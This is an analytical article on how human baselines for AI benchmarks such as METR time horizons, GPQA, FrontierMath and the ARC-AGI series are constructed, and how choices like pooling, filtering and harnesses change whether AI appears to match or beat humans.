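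A March 2026 METR analysis of noise in task lengths found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow the range for attempts to a factor of about 1.7.

This noise can inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. Some tasks rank among the longest because their lengths were overestimated by chance, so an AI that completes them gets credit for harder work than it did. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. One correction for noise lowered this to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The published interval was already wide, at 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, partly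 because METR had to guess the lengths of long tasks more often.

### AI against the contractors' own success rate

A five-hour horizon does not mean that an AI matches people on five-hour tasks, because the 50% threshold does not reflect how often people fail at those tasks.

Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human testers in the same way as for the AI, counting failures. The result was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

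A 2026 re-analysis, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, nevertheless compares AI with these contractors directly. It finds the task length at which an AI's success curve crosses the human one. On shorter tasks, the AI is more reliable than the contractors. For GPT-5 the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its ordinary time horizon of 137 minutes.

For Claude Opus 4.5, whose ordinary horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, the contractors' and Claude's success curves cross at a task length of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The crossing is so distant because Claude starts ahead and its odds of success fall only slightly faster than the contractors', by about 33% rather than about 32% each time the task length doubles. Claude was ahead at every length that anyone could test.

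The re-analysis then supposes that better-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the contractors' 22%. Reading the fitted curves at four lengths gives these success rates:

| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's contractors | Better-motivated people (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 74% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 38% | 62% |
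| 16 hours | 33% | 22% | 50% |

Claude Opus 4.5 now leads only on tasks shorter than 35.9 minutes. Claude's performance has not changed, and nobody has measured the people in the last column. How much of the contractors' failure was due to their pay determines whether Claude counted as superhuman on these tasks or fell behind people on the longer ones.

The assumed figures aren't evidence of what people can do, and the contractors' figures may be poor evidence of it. In the discussion below the re-analysis, its author concludes that Claude Opus 4.5 has basically caught up with METR's existing human testers, but says this does not make it better than properly motivated engineers. Newer models have much longer time horizons, so that conclusion is out of date. A fair test of a newer model would still need people with a good reason to finish the tasks.

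### Why the growth rate is steadier

METR's main reply to these criticisms is that the speed of progress matters more than any single model's figure. The January note for METR lists the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, among the most important results, and says that consistency mattered most in choosing conventions for human times.

An error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor multiplies all horizons by that factor, so the time between doublings stays the same. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, o1's 39-minute horizon would have to double about eight times to reach a working month of 167 hours, which would take 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would reach a month 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

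Outsiders have mostly confirmed that time horizons are growing exponentially. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. When the task contributor removed every task without a timed human success, the trend barely changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

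The argument is weaker for errors that grow with task length. Suppose METR's one-minute tasks have the right length, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. The range from one minute to 16 hours would then contain about nine doublings instead of ten, so the measured doubling time would be about 10% too short. If the whole error arose between 2 and 16 hours, however, that range would contain two doublings instead of three, and the true doubling time while AI crossed it would be 50% longer than the measured one.

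The long-run trend is therefore safer to rely on than claims that progress has recently accelerated, such as the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports. The January note acknowledges this and credits METR's Tom Cunningham with observing that most of the longer tasks lack timed human attempts. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, whose speed would make those tasks look too short and could also change the doubling time. METR's public data cannot show whether this happened.

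The same caution applies to other tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles and warns that the horizons depend on which human baseline is used.

### GPQA: experts, non-experts and filtered questions

On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the human baseline depends on whether the people tested work in the question's field. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave each question to two experts in its field and three highly educated people from other fields. The experts answered 65% correctly and the non-experts 34%, although the non-experts could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would give 25%.

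Those scores come from the full collection. AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the published scores are 81.2% for experts and 21.9% for non-experts. The people are the same, but the scores differ because of how Rein and colleagues picked the questions. They kept questions that at most one of the three non-experts got right, provided the experts got them right or an expert who missed one later understood it. The non-experts scored below chance because this filter removed many of the questions they had answered correctly.

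Filtering raises the experts' score in the same way. If every expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, two experts will both be right on about 42% of the questions. If researchers keep only those questions and score the same two experts on their original answers, the experts get 100%, while two new experts would still average 65%.

For *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and they scored 69.7%. o1 scored about 78%, above this group but below GPQA's original experts, so published results supported both the claim that it was above PhD experts and the claim that it was below them. This dispute no longer matters for GPQA because Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% in November 2025, well above both groups.

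### ForecastBench: the public and superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests how well people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. It compared 500 members of the public with 39 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, on 200 questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

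The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best AI system scored 0.122, level with the public and clearly behind the superforecasters.

AI then passed the public but not the superforecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that the public had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd. Superforecasters were still first, scoring 0.081 to the best model's 0.101 on a difficulty-adjusted scale where lower is better. The institute projected that AI would match them around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. So for at least a year, the claim that AI predicts the future better than people was true only if "people" meant the public rather than superforecasters. The comparison with the public is the right one for someone who would otherwise rely on their own guess,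 while the comparison with superforecasters is the right one for a government agency that could hire them.

### MAI-DxO: physicians without their usual references

In 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, was about four times as accurate as experienced doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was built from difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system or the doctor starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders medical tests and names a disease. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly. Twenty-one doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

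The doctors were generalists, and the journal chooses cases that are hard even for specialists. The doctors also had to work without search engines, language models or other medical references. This rule makes some sense, because a search might have led them straight to the published diagnosis. But in ordinary practice, doctors faced with a puzzling illness look things up, ask colleagues or refer the patient to a specialist.

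An earlier experiment suggests roughly how much references help. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave 20 clinicians cases from the same journal and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. The clinicians' lists included the right one about 36% of the time without help, and about 44% with internet search and standard medical resources. The same relative gain would raise the accuracy of Microsoft's doctors from 20% to roughly 25%, and MAI-DxO would then be about three times as accurate as the doctors instead of four times.

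That is only a rough guide because the two tests differ so much, but access to references alone is unlikely to close a gap of 60 points. MAI-DxO did outperform generalists working from memory, but the study does not show how it would compare with a hospital team that included the relevant specialist.

### When the people use AI

Some study participants recruited online now get their answers from AI. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and the style of their text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed people on another platform, Prolific, and 34% said they had used such tools to help answer open-ended questions.

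When some participants copy an AI's answers, the measured human score is partly the AI's, so the gap between people and the AI looks smaller than it is, whichever is ahead. Suppose people get 70% on a test and the AI gets 90%. If 30% of the participants copy the AI's answers, the measured human score is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 90, or 76%, and the AI's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. If people get 90% and the AI gets 70%, the same amount of copying lowers the human score to 84%, and people's lead also shrinks from 20 points to 14.

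Asking crowd workers not to use language models is only partly effective. In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when given no instructions about it. Requests not to use one, combined with obstacles such as disabled copying and pasting, cut that share by about half.

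METR supervised its contractors more closely. It reviewed recordings of their screens and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It allowed AI tools on the RE-Bench tasks, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores there may be too high. Close supervision is expensive, and METR had spent more than $150,000 on timing people by the time the paper came out.

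## How many people's scores become one human score

Researchers who test a group of people get a score for each person but usually publish a single human score. Suppose five people score 55, 62, 68, 75 and 90 on a test of 100 questions. Their mean score is 70 and their median is 68. An AI that scores 69 is above the median, below the mean and far below the best person's score. A headline about "AI versus humans" could be based on any of these three comparisons.

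### Five ways to combine scores

| Statistic | How to calculate it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by the number of people | How well would a randomly chosen member of the group do, on average? |
| Median | Take the middle score | What score does half of the group reach? |
| Best person | Take the highest score | Can anyone in the group match the AI? |
| Majority vote | Score the most common answer to each item | How well would the group do if it voted? |
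| Union score | Count an item as correct if anyone got it right | How many items can at least one member solve? |

The first three can be calculated from the final scores alone, but the last two require everybody's answer to every item. For example, the five people above could have a union score of 90 if the best person got right every item the others did, or 100 if at least one of the others got right each of the ten items that person missed.

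If n people answer independently and each is right with probability p, the last two have simple formulas:

majority vote = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

union score = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose five people are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. There are 10 ways to choose three people out of five, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%. The chance is 36.0% for exactly four and 16.8% for all five, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. The union, which counts as right if anyone is right, fails only when all five are wrong, a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. An AI that scored 80% would beat each person but lose to their majority vote, and one that scored 90% would beat the majority vote but lose to the union.

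| Each person is right | Majority vote of five | Union score of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.999% |

Voting raises the score when people are usually right and lowers it when they are usually wrong. The union score never falls as people are added. The majority formula assumes that everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. On a question with many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with fewer than half of the votes, so voting helps more than the table suggests.

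The best person's score also rises with the size of the group, even if everyone in it is equally skilled. If five people each have a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, the highest score among them will be about 75 on average, through luck alone. Among 100 such people, it will be about 81.

Real people's answers are not independent, because people went to similar schools and find the same questions hard. If five people all know the same 70 answers and miss the same 30, then the mean, the majority vote and the union score are all 70%. The gap between the mean and the union score therefore depends on both the number of members and how much their knowledge differs.

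Pooling raises AI scores too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level mathematics problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Comparing the number of problems solved by at least one of several people with the number solved in a single AI run therefore gives the people more attempts.

The union score is sometimes the right statistic. In a 2020 programming contest on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the winning program solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, took this as a sign that crude search could solve nearly half of the puzzles. Their question was about the puzzles, so it did not matter that no single program had solved that many.

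Majority votes also serve as answer keys, and safety reports often use medians or consensus baselines, but both uses raise problems of their own.

### FrontierMath: eight teams and one model

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark whose questions range from advanced undergraduate exercises to problems that challenge Fields Medal winners. The research group Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2025 to find out how well people do on it. About forty people took part, including outstanding mathematics undergraduates and specialists who had or were working towards a graduate degree. They formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI.

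The eight teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Their combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the strongest system on the benchmark, solved 22%, which was more than the average team but less than the best team and much less than all eight combined.

The scores differ by only a few problems. o4-mini solved five, the average team between four and five, the best team six, and all the teams combined eight. Because there were so few problems, Epoch AI considered the model roughly level with the teams. A team pools the knowledge of four or five people, so the typical participant working alone would presumably have solved fewer problems than the average team.

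If every team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, the eight teams together would be expected to solve 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 81%, of the problems. They actually solved less than half that share. The teams gave about 35 correct answers in total, all to the same eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of those problems. No team solved the other fifteen. The five problems o4-mini solved were also among the eight, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

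Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 20% to 30% for the contest because it thought neither the average nor the union was fair. Sixteen of the problems were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four, so the average underestimates how well a team with the right knowledge would do. The union overestimates human performance because it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem and the model only one.

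It then tried to estimate a human score for the whole benchmark, which has a different mix of difficulty. The method is to calculate a separate score for each difficulty tier and average the three according to the mix in the full benchmark:

| Tier | Problems in the contest | Share of contest | Share of full benchmark | Points per problem after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about undergraduate level | 4 | 17% | 20% | 5 |
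| 2, about graduate level | 3 | 13% | 40% | 13.3 |
| 3, about research level | 16 | 70% | 40% | 2.5 |

Reweighting raised the average team's score to about 30% and the union to 52%, and Epoch AI's published human range of 30% to 50% comes from these two figures. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how much the range depends on single problems. Before reweighting, every problem was worth 4.3 points. Afterwards, each of the three graduate-level problems was worth 13.3 points, so solving one more or one fewer of them would change a team's score by more than the width of the original 20–30% range.

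Epoch AI itself doubted the adjustment, because the same weights gave o4-mini 37%, but the model scored only 19% on the full benchmark. This is most likely because the contest's easier problems were easy even for their tiers. If the method inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the true range would be closer to 15% to 27%.

The mismatch affects whether the model or the humans appear to be ahead. On the 23 contest problems, o4-mini scored 22% and the average team 19%. With both scores reweighted, the model still leads, 37% to 30%. But someone who compares o4-mini's measured 19% on the full benchmark with the reweighted human 30% will conclude that people were far ahead. Epoch AI relied partly on that range when it concluded that AI was not yet superhuman on FrontierMath but soon would be.

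Other choices in the contest favoured people. Epoch AI picked problems to suit the participants' backgrounds, since no mathematician knows every field the benchmark covers. It wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, and thought AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark if breadth counted. The time limit probably worked against people. Those who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

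The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used the union score for its "Committee of Domain Experts", but a real committee could score lower. It would match the union score only if its members always recognized which of them had the right answer.

None of this affects the ranking of current models. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in 2026, according to Epoch AI, far above even the reweighted union. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder set added later. The human figures are less certain than they looked in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, most of them probably real. If the same share of the contest's problems were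 flawed, that would be seven or eight problems.

### ARC-AGI-2: what "100% human" means

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from very little information. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first in 2019, and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the first two versions, a test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

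ARC Prize's leaderboard has listed human performance as 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, although ARC-AGI-2 is harder. The two figures are different statistics. Two people tried the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. A task could enter the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries, and two independent testers later had to complete every task in the evaluation sets. This is a little stricter than a union score, which requires only one solver, but it still guarantees a human score of 100% because the researchers left out the tasks that people failed.

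The rule does not guarantee that most people can solve a task. Suppose ten people try a task that only a tenth of the population can solve. The chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 26%. A designer who tested many such tasks would keep about a quarter of them and could truthfully report that people had solved every task kept.

No individual's score lies behind the 100%. On average, each participant attempted about 33 test grids out of 1,848. There are several figures for how an average participant did:

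| Average human score | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 75% | Tasks in the final benchmark, with attempts grouped by task |
| 66% | Test grids, with all attempts pooled |
| 62% | Every attempt in the study, including grids that did not enter the benchmark |
| 60% | "Typical humans off the street", with no task set named |
| 53% or less | The semi-private tasks, which supply the leaderboard's AI scores |

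The first three figures come from Chollet and colleagues, and the 60% comes from *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The last is an outside estimate, based on an average of about 4.8 people solving each semi-private task out of the nine or ten who usually tried. The 75% is higher partly because it includes the public training tasks, which are easier.

The averaging method can change the human score even when the tasks are the same. If two people try task A and both solve it, and ten try task B and four solve it, the average by task is (100% + 40%) / 2, or 70%. The average by attempt is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

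All of these averages may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever someone looked at a task for more than five seconds, so a person who looked briefly at a hard puzzle and moved on was counted as failing it. Participants earned $5 for each solution and had 90 minutes, so moving on was often sensible. METR's contractors had the same reason to abandon hard tasks.

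A system that scored 65% on ARC-AGI-2 would be superhuman by three rows of the table and below human by the other two. On the leaderboard alone, it would be 35 points behind people. Recent models have passed all the averages. OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which is 20 points above the highest average but 5 points below the human 100%. That 100% reflects how ARC Prize selected the tasks, so finding a better-performing person would not close the gap.

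### ARC-AGI-3: the median of those who finished

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games with no instructions. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by experimenting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces it, describes tests of 486 people on 414 candidate games. A game was considered for the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level on first exposure.

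Again, therefore, people "can solve 100%" of the games. But the score measures something else, which ARC Prize calls Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions an AI needs on each level with a human baseline for that level:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the baseline number of actions and a is the AI's number. If the baseline is 10 and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100% on the level. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. If it fails the level, it scores zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking isn't counted for either humans or the AI.

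A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 counted once, level 2 twice and so on, because the early levels are easy by design. An AI that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%.

Squaring makes scores look lower than a simple count of completed levels would. When the benchmark came out, the leading models all scored below 1%, compared with 100% for humans, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned that people and machines were not measured on the same scale. *ARC-AGI-3* defends the formula as a way to penalize brute force. Without squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as a person would still score 50%.

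However, the models scored below 1% because they completed almost no levels, not because of the formula. ARC Prize stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completed was worth at least about 4%. The models would have trailed people on any of the five statistics.

At launch, the baseline h was the second-lowest number of actions a first-time player had needed to complete the level. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution. One lucky player could therefore set a baseline that skill alone would not meet. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who was very efficient on most levels could make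 up for a poor score on one. The score for a whole game is still capped at 100%.

Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions, and an AI takes 40. The AI scores (24/40)², or 36%, if the baseline is the second-best player, and (30/40)², or 56%, if it is the median player. In practice, the two changes together raised scores by only half a percentage point when ARC Prize made them, which is unsurprising because the models failed nearly every level.

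The April version of the paper contains both definitions. Its chapter on scoring uses the second-best player, and a later chapter on human performance uses the median.

The median also covers only people who completed the level, although "median player" suggests someone in the middle of the whole group. In the results ARC Prize published for 342 human plays of the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 plays, or 42%. The median for a final level therefore leaves out more than half of the people who started the game.

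The exact rule, which ARC Prize sets out in its scoring documentation, is to rank those who completed the level by fewest actions and take the middle one, or the slower of the two middle ones. If four people completed the level, the third is the baseline, and if five did, it is again the third. Applied to the published table, the rule gives these positions for the baseline player on the last level:

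| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it | Baseline player's rank on the last level |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6th of 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 5th of 13 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 4th of 12 |
| re86 | 11 | 5 | 3rd of 11 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 8th of 54 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 2nd of 12 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 2nd of 14 |

Across all 25 games, the baseline player on the last level ranks, on average, just outside the top quarter of everyone who tried the game. Everyone finished r11l, so the baseline player there is the median of all who tried. Only two of the twelve people who tried sp80 finished it, and the baseline player is one of them. The median of all twelve completed only two of the six levels. Five of the 25 games had only two or three finishers. On the last level of those games, which carries the most weight, the median finisher is also the second-best player, so the April change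 made no difference.

Ten people tested the game ft09, which has six levels. Four completed all six, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Under the scoring rules that apply to AI, their average score would be 46% even if each of them had been perfectly efficient on every level they completed.

The same calculation for all 25 games gives the average tester a score of at most about 64%. This upper bound assumes that testers missing from the published top-ten lists got as far as those lists allow. The real average must be lower, because about half of the people who complete a level need more actions than the baseline and lose marks for it. A human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore represents a hypothetical player who completes every level, each in the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

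Some of the failures are poor evidence of ability. Testers had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so many people gave up. They had the same $5 incentive to move on as in ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the researchers excluded only sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort.

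The official scale can hide strong performance. In a run described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent from November 2026 completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. It needed no more actions than the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, and 23% fewer on the median completed level. It scored 59.4% on the official scale, mostly because it got nothing for the 40 levels it failed.

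The average tester could not have scored above 64% on the same games and probably scored well below that, even though a human score of 100% makes the AI's score look like little more than half of human ability. ARC Prize warns against treating public-set scores as evidence of progress because developers, unlike the testers, can study those games in advance.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model, two scores

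OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and ARC Prize published two sets of results for it the same day. They came from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the "Standard harness" lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The scores come from the semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

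| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had matched and surpassed people in action efficiency. In OpenAI's announcement, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

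The summary of ARC Prize's report calls the comparison figure the "median tested human", but according to the body, the median covers only players who completed the level. This wording understates Astra's lead. The median tested human had already dropped out by the last levels of many public games. If the semi-private games are similar, an AI that finished them would outperform that person no matter how many actions it took.

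With the less favourable Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is below the baseline player's official 100%, but probably better than the average person ARC Prize tested. The average tester could score no more than about 64% on the public games, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private ones as significantly harder for people as well as AI. Without the human results for the semi-private games, this comparison with the average tester remains an inference.

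ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

The foundation had been stricter at launch, excluding specially built harnesses from the official leaderboard because they could contain a human's solution to the puzzles. It cited one harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. According to The Decoder, Chollet argued that ordinary people solve the games without special help and that a general intelligence should too.

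OpenAI objected that the official set-up left out two settings its models normally use. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With both settings on, Sol completed all six levels of the game cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says these settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, unlike a harness that contains strategies for the games.

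OpenAI has the better argument about memory when models are compared with people. A human player does not forget every unwritten thought between moves, so the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test. The standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

Critics objected mainly to how OpenAI and the press used the number. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol uses a different harness for each model. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. It also notes that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points, so the harness made more difference than the reasoning setting.

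TNW also reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, object to companies rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI's results table does give each model's best score at any level of effort, so it compares the best of several AI runs with a median of people. This matters little with the adapter, where all six of Astra's scores lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, but a great deal with the standard harness, where they range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

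ARC Prize had already tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and simulators for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, and that nobody yet knew how robust its ability to model unfamiliar worlds was. ARC Prize agrees that beating the median player does not establish AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with the adapter, so this scale cannot measure further improvement.

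## When people disagree about the right answer

An ARC-AGI puzzle has one solution that a computer can check, but many benchmarks rely on human judgement, such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart or whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers therefore ask several annotators and usually take the majority vote as the answer key. A test taker then loses a mark for siding with the minority, even if the minority has a good case.

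### How a majority vote can make a model look superhuman

Suppose a test has ten items with two possible answers each. On six of them, 95% of people choose the same answer. On the other four, 60% choose one answer and 40% choose the other. If the key is the answer that most of the population would give, the average person's expected score is

(6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 81%

A model that always gives the majority answer scores 100%. Of its 19-point lead, 16 points come from the four contested items. It can earn those 16 points without understanding the items any better than people do, by learning which answer is more popular and always giving it.

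A model can even outscore the average person overall while doing worse on the items with an obvious answer. If it matches the key on 85% of the clear items and 90% of the contested ones, it scores 87% overall. That is six points above the average person, who scores ten points higher than the model on the clear items.

Real answer keys usually come from a handful of annotators, so luck also affects them. On a 60–40 item, a panel of five picks the less popular answer 32% of the time, and two separate panels would disagree on 43% of such items. Against a five-person key, the majority-following model would score about 87% on average and a person from outside the panel about 78%. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) point out in *STABLEVAL* that when a single vote decides an item, dropping one annotator can change the answer and reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores.

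In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in medicine. They used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, and compared four AI models with three other radiologists. The table shows how the radiologists and two of the models did on "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. F1 balances missed devices against false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

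| Annotators who gave the majority answer | Images | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| All images | 500 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The models score slightly higher than the radiologists on images the annotators disagreed about, but 22 points lower on images they all agreed about. A benchmark made up mostly of contested images would have made the models look as good as radiologists, even though they are much worse at the task.

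The result for enlarged hearts is weaker evidence, even though the gap is more striking. Gemini 3 trails the radiologists by only 2 points overall (0.66 to 0.68) but by 35 points on the 162 unanimous images. Only about six of those images show an enlarged heart, so a few misses could produce the whole 35-point gap. By comparison, about 158 of the unanimous images for support devices show a device.

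Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts score poorly. With five annotators, these levels are rough, because five radiologists will still split 3–2 about one time in four on an item that 80% of radiologists would agree on. A 3–2 split also does not show why the annotators disagreed.

### Mistakes, ambiguous items and different views

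Annotators may disagree because some made a mistake, because the item or the instructions are ambiguous, or because they understand the question in the same way but hold different views. If the cause is a mistake, a right answer exists and annotators can find it by working more carefully. If the item or the instructions are ambiguous, they need clearer wording, or the key needs to accept an answer for each reading. If annotators hold different views, a key with a single answer favors one view over the others.

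Grading eye scans is a good example of a task where raters make mistakes. Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to the most advanced form. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 images separately. The specialists then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

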